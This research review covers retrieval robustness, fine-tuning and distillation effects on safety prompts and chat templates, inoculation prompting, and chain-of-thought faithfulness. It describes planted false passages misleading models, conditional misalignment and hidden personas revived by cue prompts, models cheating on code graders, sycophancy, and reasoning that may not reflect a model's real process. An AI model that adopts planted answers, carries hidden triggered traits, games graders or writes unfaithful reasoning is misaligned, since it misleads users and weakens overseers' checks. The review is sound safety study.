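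Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, separated these cases by counting an error only if the model gave the wrong answer they had planted. They took a passage that supported the right answer and changed one assertion so that it gave a plausible alternative of the same type. Each model read the edited passage under two instructions. The strict one told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, while the soft one let its prior knowledge override them. In one case, the right answer was the game series Tomb Raider and the edited passage said Uncharted. The model answered Tomb Raider under the soft instruction and Uncharted under the strict one.

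They tested 15 systems. The averages below are for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The misled columns cover only the questions that each model answered correctly without any passages. The accuracy columns cover all questions and use unedited passages.

| Systems | Misled, soft | Misled, strict | Accuracy with clean passages, soft | Accuracy with clean passages, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
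| Seven models used through an API, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.8% | 21.9% | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| Four open models with 7–9 billion weights | 24.5% | 37.0% | 78.5% | 79.0% |
| Four search agents | 37.6% | 48.0% | 83.3% | 83.2% |

The strict instruction more than doubled the rate at which the API models adopted the planted answer, and it did not improve accuracy when the passages were sound. The adoption rate was higher under the strict instruction for every system and every dataset. On US medical licensing questions, GPT-5.6 adopted the planted answer 9.8% of the time under the soft instruction and 21.4% under the strict one. Human checkers found that 88% of a sample of 1,000 edits met all their criteria, and excluding the flawed edits slightly widened the difference between instructions.

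The results for the search agents come closest here to a test of the effect of training. Developers trained these language models by reinforcement learning to work with a search engine. Even under the soft instruction, the agents followed false passages about as often as the ordinary open models did under the strict one. We would expect this if their training had rewarded following search results. But the comparison lacks a matched baseline, and each system faced its own set of questions, so Zhou and colleagues rightly do not attribute the result to training.

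Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) reported much more reassuring results in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*. They tested 11 models on 1,500 questions, with between 5 and 100 real search results from Wikipedia, and called the models' robustness surprisingly high. One of their measures, the no-degradation rate, is the share of cases in which a model answers at least as well with the search results as without them. All the models scored above 80%, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%.

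Part of the difference comes from the documents, since ordinary search results rarely contain a false claim written to fit the question. Much of the rest comes from how the no-degradation rate is calculated. It counts every question, including those the model got wrong without documents, and a wrong answer can't get worse. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly without documents, then gets a quarter of those wrong when given documents, its no-degradation rate is still 85%.

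Some larger models looked less robust than smaller ones because they had more correct answers to lose. Mistral-Large scored higher than o3-mini without documents. With documents, it gave wrong answers to about 14% of all questions that it had previously answered correctly, and its score fell below both o3-mini's and its own score without documents. Cao and colleagues estimate that a model that never lost correct answers this way would gain about 12 points.

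### When a model ignores a correct document

The API models in RAG-Stress resisted the planted answer nearly four times out of five, even when instructed to treat the documents as the main source of truth. This seems sensible because the passage was false, but the same behaviour would have produced an outdated answer if the passage had correctly updated what the model learned in training. A test that uses only false documents can't distinguish a model that spots errors from one that relies on its memory.

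Two projects tried to correct that leaning by weakening recall. *ParamMute* (2025) addresses models that answer from memory even with the correct document in front of them. Feed-forward layers store much of a transformer's factual knowledge, and the method scales down the output of selected ones by a factor λ. The researchers trained the model with λ at 0 and could raise it later. At 0, its closed-book results were on average 20.28% below those of an ordinary fine-tuned model, and at 1 they were 2.52% above. Much of the knowledge therefore remained in the weights, and λ controlled access to it. Some of the loss may not be factual memory, because one of the three tests, GSM8K, consists of school arithmetic problems.

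The gentler λ settings matter in practice because a model with its recall switched off follows documents more closely but has little else to draw on when the search finds nothing. Training with retrieval can accidentally produce the same dependence on documents.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, kept most facts from entering a model's weights by replacing the names of people, places and organisations in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. They also trained a matching standard model on the original text. Without retrieved documents, the model trained on placeholders answered questions with near-chance accuracy. With retrieved Wikipedia passages, the version with 1.7 billion weights scored 44.9% on Natural Questions, compared with 35.7% for the standard model, and 63.4% on TriviaQA, compared with 52.8%.

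The score rose from 86.1 to 89.4 when the retrieved passages included the right one, and from 54.3 to 62.7 when they did not. Most of the advantage therefore came from handling poor evidence better, partly by declining to answer more often. This is only weak evidence that the standard model had been ignoring good documents in favour of memory. The software also replaced names in the test questions with placeholders, so the model could not have recalled facts by name.

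### Why both failures occur in one model

Over-reliance on documents and neglect of them may sound like opposite settings of a single dial, in which case a model should suffer from one or the other. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, found both at once. Pandey divided questions by whether each model could answer them closed-book, then supplied either ordinary search results or a passage chosen because it contained the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the largest of the models that Pandey ran in compressed form, the percentages of correct answers were:

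| Questions | No passage | Search results | Passage containing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly closed-book | 100 | 48.8 | 58.4 |
| Answered wrongly closed-book | 0 | 8.0 | 14.6 |

When given a passage containing the answer, the model got over 40% of the questions it already knew wrong, and got only about one in seven of the others right. It would still score about 92% by Cao and colleagues' measure, because it knew so few answers. In most of the failures, the output had no meaningful overlap with the passage. A 3-billion-weight model scored about the same whether the prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge (12.5%) or told it to use the context (12.0%), and it scored 19.5% with no documents.

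Pandey counted only exact matches as correct. Accepting wordy or partial answers would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. A passage can also contain the right words without answering the question, but dropping the least relevant 15% of passages barely changed the results.

Using a document takes at least two abilities, setting memory aside and finding the answer in the text. In Pandey's small models, the passage often disrupted recall, but the models failed to find the answer in it. This seems to be largely a weakness of small models, since the API models in RAG-Stress answered about 90% of questions correctly with clean passages.

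Stronger models can fail in both directions for another reason, which a simplified rule makes clear. Suppose a model follows a document whenever

support in the document + push from the instruction > strength of the memory

How strongly a model remembers a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appeared in training, which is a poor guide to whether it is still true. A company's famous former chief executive may appear in thousands of training texts, so a single retrieved notice of a successor might not change the model's answer. The same model might recall an obscure date correctly but weakly, and replace it with a misprint from a retrieved document. A firmer instruction to trust retrieved documents would correct the answer about the chief executive but make errors like the one about the date more common.

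Real models are more complicated, but attempts to shift the balance have run into this trade-off. In a separate check of two 8-billion-weight models, Zhou and colleagues found that the strict instruction raised adoption of planted answers by 14.0 and 9.7 points. It did not clearly increase how often correct documents fixed answers the models had got wrong without them. Cao and colleagues tried to reduce reliance on the documents by having models draft an answer from memory and then read the draft alongside the documents. The models lost fewer correct answers, but their best open-book scores tended to be lower, because the draft also made them less likely to adopt correct answers from the documents.

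## System prompts and chat templates

A retrieved document changes with every question, but a system prompt or chat template is usually the same in every example of a fine-tuning run. A constant input can't help a model choose between answers, so it might seem to have no effect on what the model learns. The problem is that the examples never show what to do when the format is missing. If every example uses the format f, training lowers only this quantity:

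average of −log p(answer | f, question)

A model that gives the trained kind of answer in any format has the same training loss as a model that gives it only after f. The loss therefore doesn't measure how far the training carries over to other formats, which depends on how the network happens to generalise.

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, measured how much the prompt format can matter. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2-Chat, an open model from Meta, on school mathematics problems. In one run they wrapped each problem in extra wording taken from Alpaca, an earlier model. After this training, accuracy on problems with that wording rose from 20.6% to 33.1%, but accuracy in the plain chat format, without the wording, fell from 20.3% to 15.6%.

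The wording wasn't even useful, since a model fine-tuned in the plain format scored 33.4% there. The removal cost is therefore 17.5 points and the competence gap 17.8, which makes the Alpaca wording a real case of a redundant input. (The score counts exact matches, so some of the loss may come from answers in an unexpected layout.)

A model can come to depend on a fixed system prompt even when the prompt is unrelated to what the model is being taught. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, fine-tuned models under unrelated system prompts such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." In five of their seven set-ups, at least one trained trait was clearly weaker when they tested without the prompt. They call this conditionalization, where a trait appears much more strongly with a certain pattern than with a range of prompts that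 lack it. Varying the system prompt doesn't fully prevent the effect, because the marker tokens around the prompt stay the same. The effect is also inconsistent, and in a set-up that taught Spanish and capital letters, unrelated prompts made the traits carry over better. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of the variation.

### A safety prompt that lost its effect

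Many operators add a safety prompt, a system prompt that asks the model to be helpful but avoid harm. Lyu and colleagues studied how fine-tuning a model on harmless data changes the prompt's effect. They tested the Llama models on 400 direct requests for harmful help and had GPT-4 grade each response from 1 to 5. The compliance column below counts only responses with the worst grade. The fine-tuning results are averages over three runs.

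| Format in fine-tuning | Format in use | Mathematics accuracy | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Plain chat | 20.3% | 2.75% |
| No fine-tuning | Safety prompt | 6.5% | 0% |
| Plain chat | Plain chat | 33.4% | 11.00% |
| Safety prompt | Safety prompt | 33.5% | 18.08% |
| Safety prompt | Plain chat | 31.6% | 6.83% |
| Plain chat | Safety prompt | 30.0% | 1.08% |

Using the same format in training and deployment is common practice, but it gave the highest rate of harmful compliance in the table. Leaving the safety prompt out of training and adding it afterwards cut the rate from 18.08% to 1.08% and lowered mathematics accuracy by 3.5 points. Lyu and colleagues recommend this combination, which they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing".

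The model trained with the safety prompt was also less safe with the prompt than without it. Llama 2-Chat showed the same reversal after fine-tuning on medical dialogues and on general instructions, although the differences were only two or three percentage points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the prompt still helped after mathematics training with the safety prompt, but far less than it had in the original model. It reduced harmful compliance from 36.3% to 27.0% after training, compared with a reduction from 27.3% to 0.75% before.

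A mismatch helps because fine-tuning makes the model more likely to answer, especially in the format of the training examples. The mathematics examples all pair a request with a helpful answer, so refusing is never the right response. If their format includes the safety prompt, the model learns to answer in the same context that used to make it cautious. If the prompt is absent, training has less effect on the link between the prompt and refusal. The mathematics skill must also survive the change of format, and most of it does. In the safety-prompt format, the mismatched model kept 87% of the gain that matched training gave.

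This explanation fits the numbers, but Lyu and colleagues caution that nobody understands the mechanism well. A more specific possibility is that training weakened the safety prompt's influence because this alone could reduce the loss considerably. The prompt had lowered the original Llama model's mathematics accuracy from 20.3% to 6.5%. That can't be the whole cause, because the same prompt lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by less than two points and still lost most of its protective effect. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo in the plain format and adding the prompt later kept harmful compliance to 4.5%.

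After a model has trained with one safety prompt, switching to another doesn't reliably reverse the rise in harmful compliance. Lyu and colleagues tried a shorter version of the prompt and one written for a different model, but harmful compliance remained noticeably higher. Placing an example of a refused request before the user's message worked much better on Llama, reducing the rate to 1.58%.

The researchers also mixed 2,483 harmful requests with safe replies into the mathematics data. In a single run with the safety prompt in both training and testing, this reduced compliance with direct harmful requests from 15.75% to 2.5%. Compliance with harmful requests written in the style of the mathematics problems fell proportionally less, from 38% to 12%. Training without the safety prompt and adding it only at testing gave a rate of 5% on those requests, without any safety examples. The safety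 examples seem to have taught the model to refuse similar requests, while adding the prompt only at testing seems to have protected refusals more broadly.

### Templates in distillation

Distillation trains a small student model to match the probabilities that a larger teacher gives each next token. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the chat template also matters in distillation. They took three students with 2 or 3 billion weights, each already trained to refuse harmful requests, and distilled them on about 15,000 harmless instructions. Half of the loss came from the reference answers and half from the teacher's probabilities. They trained one version of each student on the instructions in its usual chat template and another on the same text without the template's markers.

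The table gives the percentage of harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a standard collection, that each model went along with. Lower is safer.

| Student | Format in use | Before distillation | Distilled without markers | Distilled with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Chat | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| LLaMA | No markers | 35.2 | 50.6 | 54.4 |
| Gemma | Chat | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma | No markers | 19.9 | 41.0 | 71.5 |
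| Qwen | Chat | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen | No markers | 44.9 | 57.7 | 54.1 |

Distilling without the markers made the students less safe, but mostly in the format without markers. Gemma's rate rose by 21 points in that format and by 3 points in the chat format, which ordinary users get. Distilling with the markers made the students less safe in both formats. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, leaving out the markers gave less protection. LLaMA's rate in the chat format still rose from 12.2% to 29.8%, compared with a rise to 39.8% when distillation included the markers.

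Distilling without markers hurt performance much more than in the mathematics experiment. Budathoki and colleagues scored the usefulness of answers by their overlap with reference answers, and students distilled without markers gained only a sixth to a half as much as the others. They may have stayed safe in the chat format because the training had little effect in that format. Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation because LLaMA distilled without markers was less useful than LLaMA fine-tuned in the ordinary way with them, but also less safe on HarmBench. However, the two models differ in training method as well as template, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

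Measurements inside the networks are equally ambiguous. Researchers can find a "refusal direction" in a model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The cosine similarity between this direction before and after distillation was 0.97 to 0.99 without markers (1 means the same direction), but only 0.53 to 0.75 with them. All of these measurements used the chat format, so a student model would also show little change if its training hadn't carried over to that format.

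The teacher also reads a template, and giving the teacher and student different formats removed most of the damage. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was 51.4% when both had the markers, 18.3% when only the student did, and 16.9% when only the teacher did. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main driver, but the combination seems to matter far more than either template alone. They report only safety scores for the mismatched pairs, so the lower rates may just reflect students that learned less from their teachers.

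To see whether one part of the template was responsible, they removed parts of it at test time and reran HarmBench. The numbers are the percentage points by which the students distilled with markers exceeded the original students.

| Template at test time | LLaMA | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | +27.6 | +8.0 | +13.1 |
| Without start and end markers | +9.4 | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Without user and assistant labels | +2.4 | +8.2 | −3.0 |
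| Request alone | +4.1 | +2.5 | +0.6 |

No single marker explains the loss in all three families. The small differences in the lower rows are partly misleading, because the original models became less safe when the template was incomplete. Without the user and assistant labels, the original Qwen model's harmful compliance rose from 17.7% to 48.8%. Its refusals already depended on the template before distillation, which fits other evidence that chat models' safety decisions depend partly on the template's tokens.

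### Tying a trait to an instruction on purpose

Training can accidentally tie a skill to a prompt, and developers can use the same effect to contain a bad habit. In inoculation prompting, a method from Tan and colleagues, the training examples include an instruction asking for an unwanted trait, and the instruction is left out when the model is used. Context distillation has the opposite aim of training a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme studied inoculation prompting for models that learn to cheat on the automatic tests used to grade their code. Better grading would stop such cheating from earning rewards, but it can be hard or expensive to build.

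With the instruction present, the model makes little error on the trait it names, so training does little to make that trait general, as in Tan and colleagues' experiment with Spanish and capital letters. Riché and Warncke suggest that the model also quickly learns a strong link between the instruction and the trait, which removes the remaining need for a general version.

Tan and colleagues also tested the method on data in which the traits appeared in separate examples. Half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that replied in Spanish about 60% of the time. They then added "You always speak in Spanish" to only the Spanish examples. The new model reliably answered in French when tested without that instruction.

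The more serious use of inoculation prompts is to reduce emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a test on three models with 6.9 billion weights. Without inoculation, 6.6% to 7.3% of their answers were misaligned. With a strongly worded inoculation prompt in training, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 0.3%. Prompts that did not ask for the trait gave less protection. This comparison matters because Riché and Warncke could sometimes match the effect of an inoculation prompt with an irrelevant sentence.

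*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already used the method in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Prompts that bring the trait back

Inoculation is useful only if the trait doesn't appear without the instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-4.1 with a training set that could give it a hidden persona. The set mixed 90 questions into about 3,000 ordinary examples. The answers to the 90 questions matched details of Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer, and each question included the same odd formatting instruction. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies to questions in that format.

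Dubiński and colleagues then repeated the training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as an inoculation. In nine of ten runs, the model rarely or never claimed the persona without a system prompt, which was less often than after the original training. With the training prompt, it claimed the persona almost every time, much more reliably than the model trained without the inoculation.

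Other prompts worked as cues too. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" means the opposite of the training prompt, yet it often brought the persona back. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", models that differed only in their random seed ranged from never claiming to be Hitler to doing so in up to 90% of replies. A second inoculation prompt was about answering personal questions as a famous person of the last century might have. It suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts revived it.

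Dubiński and colleagues suspected that a model's behavior might be tied more closely to its training prompt if the model learned from its own outputs, as it does in most reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that asked for false trivia answers and honesty about everything else. When another model had written the false answers, GPT-4.1 later gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of unrelated questions under the same prompt. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and prompts with a similar form or the opposite meaning no longer had any effect. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

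A made-up word might avoid accidental matches, since ordinary prompts wouldn't contain it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new "quarantine" token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model. They trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents describing AI systems that misbehave in quarantine mode and behave normally elsewhere. Then they fine-tuned it on risky advice about money, health and extreme sports, with a system prompt that contained the quarantine token.

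| System prompt in the test (never containing the token) | Risky advice |
|---|---|
| An AI assistant, with no mode named | 21% |
| An AI assistant in sandbox mode | 38% |
| An AI assistant in simulation mode | 43% |
| An AI assistant in quarantine mode | 51% |

A comparable model without inoculation gave risky advice 49% of the time, so the ordinary word "quarantine" removed the whole benefit. None of the four prompts produced risky advice before the fine-tuning on it. Plain inoculation prompting also did better than the special token on this test.

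In a reinforcement learning experiment, models trained with the special token learned another unintended cue. O'Brien and colleagues rewarded models for giving risky advice while following precise formatting instructions, such as ending each sentence with a given word. Afterwards, adding formatting instructions to an unrelated question made misaligned answers more common in the models trained with the token, even when the token was absent. Models trained with a plain inoculation prompt were barely affected. The researchers think the plain prompt already predicted the bad behaviour so well that these models had nothing more to learn from the formatting, much as an easy cue can keep a network from learning a harder one.

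It is hard to guess from a prompt's wording whether it will bring a trait back. Kwon and colleagues found a better predictor in the model's internal activity. They recorded the activity at the last token of each test prompt, before the model began its answer, and compared it with the average for the inoculated training examples. The more similar the two were, the more often the trait returned. For misalignment, the rank correlation was 0.89 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in a 14-billion-parameter one, where 1 would mean that similarity ranked the prompts perfectly. A standard measure of similarity in meaning had correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. For a habit of writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for internal similarity and slightly below zero for similarity in meaning. These results cover two behaviours in one model family, and Kwon and colleagues did not test whether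 changing the internal activity would change the trait.

Trainers write the cue, but they don't control which cue the model learns. The learned cue was broader than intended when "sandbox" or a prompt with the opposite meaning worked in place of the original instruction. It was narrower than intended in the first mathematics experiment, where the developers wanted a general skill but got one that worked best with particular wording.

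A model can also pick up a cue that nobody wrote explicitly. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that involved fish contained something poisonous. The model then gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but when they changed a message about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. With 20% insecure code, under 0.4% of answers were misaligned in the usual test, but 22.3% were misaligned when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of code.

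Commercial training also combines many separate datasets, each with its own typical format and phrasing. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several odd behaviours to such accidental patterns and found these behaviours in leading models, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1. In one case, a model rejected true facts when the question had a particular format.

### Adding examples without the instruction

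Riché and Warncke tried to weaken unintended associations by rewording the inoculation prompt, often in thousands of ways, so that no exact string appeared throughout the data. This often restored wanted traits that a single fixed prompt had suppressed, but in most set-ups it also made the unwanted traits more common.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, gave the inoculation prompt, which asks for the unwanted trait, to only some of the training examples. They considered data in which almost every answer combines a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as dangerous advice about sports that includes useful historical background. Inoculating every example never shows the model how to answer when the prompt doesn't ask for the unwanted trait. Their method, stratified inoculation, sets aside a small group of answers that show only the wanted trait. In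 the main experiments, this clean group made up 5% of the data, and they repeated it until it made up 25% of the training examples. The clean answers appeared under many prompts, some neutral, some unrelated and some asking the model not to show the unwanted trait. The other 75% kept the inoculation prompt.

The unwanted trait appeared less often than with ordinary inoculation in all six set-ups, and the models kept more of the wanted trait on average. Repeating the clean examples explained only part of this, because the results improved less when Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated them just as often but put the inoculation prompt on everything. With repetition, 5% clean data suppressed the trait about as well as 25% or 50% did without it.

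The main difficulty is finding the clean examples, which someone has to identify with confidence. Bad answers that slipped into the clean group made the unwanted trait considerably more common, because they taught the model to show it without being asked. Leaving a clean answer under the inoculation prompt did little harm, so it makes sense to be strict about what counts as clean. The clean answers also have to show the wanted trait. In a test meant to teach French, a model trained with clean answers that weren't in French spoke hardly more French than before training. Even with good clean examples, the model showed more unwanted behaviour across the whole range of test prompts than a model trained entirely on clean data.

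Stratified inoculation also leaves the trait available to anyone who asks for it. Replacing some of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones weakens this access roughly in proportion. When half of them were replaced, the prompt produced about half as much of the trait. Africa and Holmes tried to block access altogether. They trained a new token to stand for the unwanted trait, used it as the whole inoculation prompt, kept the clean examples, and deleted the token before deployment so that users couldn't type it.

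Africa and Holmes compared stratified inoculation with the deleted token on harmful advice and unusual tastes in art, using three models with 27 to 32 billion weights. In the comparisons that could show a difference, a plain English request for the trait produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time after stratified inoculation, and at most 8% of the time with the deleted token. Their tests indicate that the trait is still in the model but harder to reach. An attacker with the model's weights could recover much of it in two of the three models. One model, OLMo, also lost some of the wanted trait, showing it in 15% to 49% of answers instead of about 50%. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes another removable cue, a small set of extra weights, but in Africa and Holmes's comparison it erased the wanted trait.

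The deleted token did not work against harassment or sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. Ordinary inoculation does not work well against sycophancy either. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models on users' false claims about greatest common divisors, where a good reply has to reject the claim and give the right number. Inoculation rarely produced such replies. It can make a model agree less often without teaching it the right answer.

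## Written reasoning before an answer

Unlike system prompts and retrieved documents, which come from outside the model, a chain of thought is written by the model using only its weights and the context it already has. If removing it lowers accuracy, writing it must have helped the model recall or work out something it could not produce at once. If removing it changes nothing, the text may be post-hoc reasoning that explains an answer the model had already reached.

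### Why a model may need to write

A puzzle illustrates Korbak and colleagues' argument about serial steps. Suppose everyone in a large group holds a slip with another person's name on it, and the task is to find the name on the twentieth slip in the chain that starts with Anna's. Each lookup needs the result of the one before, so the lookups can't run in parallel. A transformer with 64 layers can run at most 64 layers in sequence before it writes its first token, but up to 6,400 by the hundredth. The puzzle becomes easy if the model writes down each name as it goes.

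Chen and colleagues proved a version of this limit in 2024. In a single pass, a transformer with L layers can't apply L functions one after another if

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of attention heads in each layer, d the size of each head, p the number of bits per value and n the length of the prompt. The theorem says little about ordinary use. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated that for a 28-layer model with 7 billion weights, it guarantees failure only when the prompt reaches about 10^(10^34) tokens. Whether the limit matters for a maths problem of a few hundred tokens is therefore a question for experiments.

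Writing may also help a model connect things it never saw together. It might have read many texts that link A with B or B with C, but none that link A with C. *Why think step by step?* (2023) proves, for a simple case in which the variables form a chain, that estimating C by way of B is less biased than estimating it directly from A. In its experiments on artificial data, intermediate steps helped only when the training samples were local, meaning that each covered a cluster of closely related variables.

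### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the text

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four interventions that researchers still use. The team tested a chat model with 175 billion weights on eight multiple-choice tests and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question. The samples averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards.

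To look for post-hoc reasoning, the researchers cut off each sample of reasoning after every sentence and asked for an answer. They also had another model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, then had the original model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four, and the model had to find what share of the population owned at least four. It had correctly answered 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the choices, and picked 4.67%.

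Lanham and colleagues used the other two interventions to test whether the reasoning helps in ways a reader can't see. A model might encode information in its choice of words, so they had another model paraphrase the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy barely changed. The extra tokens might also let the network do more computation, so they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. The dots never improved accuracy and slightly lowered it on some tests.

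The last two columns of the table summarise the cutting and mistake experiments. A score of 0 means the intervention never changed the answer, and a higher score means it changed the answer more often or still changed it at later points in the reasoning.

| Test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of cutting | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
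| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 88 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reasoning sometimes had a large influence on the answers but little effect on accuracy. On AQuA, it changed over 60% of the answers but raised accuracy by only 15 points, so many of the changes didn't help. On LogiQA, it had the second-largest influence but barely improved accuracy. On HellaSwag, removing the reasoning raised accuracy.

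Lanham and colleagues asked for the final answer in a new turn, with the question still in the context. The model could have solved the problem again there, which would make the written reasoning look less important than it was. The researchers also could not independently observe what happened inside the network, so they could rule out some explanations but could not confirm that the text described the real process.

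### Tasks that need it and tasks that don't

Kurtulush compared the accuracy of three open chat models on five tests, with and without reasoning. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens when reasoning, but otherwise had to answer directly, within 32 tokens on most tests, 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval, where the answer is code. Each cell gives accuracy without reasoning, then with it.

| Test | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Average gain |
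|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 | 60.6 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 | 60.5 |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 | 3.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 | 1.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 | 1.2 |

Even the small gain on MMLU may come mostly from mathematics. Kurtulush cites a study by Sprague and colleagues, which found that 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the response.

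On the maths tests, accuracy without reasoning fell as the problems got longer. Qwen-32B answered 45.5% of MATH problems correctly when they involved one equation and 15.4% when they involved seven or more. With reasoning, the figures were 88.3% and 82.7%. The number of equations is a crude measure of serial depth, but the pattern is what the theory predicts. Memorised answers don't seem to explain the gain on GSM8K, which stayed at 60 to 65 points when Kurtulush used versions of the problems with new names and numbers. But they could explain part of the high scores without reasoning on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Kurtulush has no explanation for the 29 points that Qwen-7B lost on programming.

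The comparison doesn't show that the benefit comes from the content of the text, since a model that writes 600 tokens also does far more computation than one that writes five. It's also unclear how much of the 60 points comes from dependence that training created. These models learned to solve maths problems in writing, and a model that had practised direct answers might do better under the 32-token limit.

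In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-weight model on GSM8K, in an experiment that Kurtulush also cites. The model scored 20.6% when trained to write out the steps and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. The second score is the closest we have to a never-given baseline, which puts the advantage of having the input over never having had it at 15.4 points. For that model at least, training to answer directly did not make up for the lack of written steps.

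### What a planted error shows

Removing the reasoning shows whether the model needs some text. It doesn't show whether the model goes where the text leads. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by changing one step in a correct solution, deleting everything after it and making the model continue. They scored the answer at the end of the continued text, without a new turn in which the model could start afresh. For Gemma-2-9B, the main model in the study, the share of cases that ended in a wrong answer was:

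| Planted error | GSM8K | Hard multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

On GSM8K, the model nearly always reached the right answer anyway, though it explicitly corrected the changed number in only 1.6% of cases. In Jia and Mu's statistical model, task difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and error type for 0.8%. The second figure probably understates the effect of error type, which makes a 46-point difference in the right-hand column. A wrong number seems to do the most damage when the rest of the solution is calculated from it.

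The effect also varied by subject within MMLU, from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts. A need for serial computation doesn't easily explain the second figure, because looking up a fact doesn't take a long series of steps. The planted statements included confident claims that a wrong option was correct. A model that remembered the fact only weakly may have accepted such a claim, much as it would accept a false statement in a retrieved document. Error injection can't be used to distinguish this kind of deference from a real need to calculate.

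The results for the other two models complicate the pattern further. Each cell gives the share of wrong answers after a planted error, with the model's normal accuracy in brackets. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
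| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Llama was less accurate than Gemma and followed the errors more often, so difficulty here depends on the model. The DeepSeek model, which learned from a stronger reasoning model's written solutions, was the least accurate on two of the three tests, yet it resisted the errors well. It seems to have learned to check its work. Resisting the errors therefore doesn't show that a model could do without its reasoning.

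Some of the answers marked wrong on BIG-Bench Hard were scoring mistakes. In a random sample of Gemma's results, human readers put the rate on that benchmark at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. They found 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K, so the benchmarks stay in the same order, but the differences between them are smaller.

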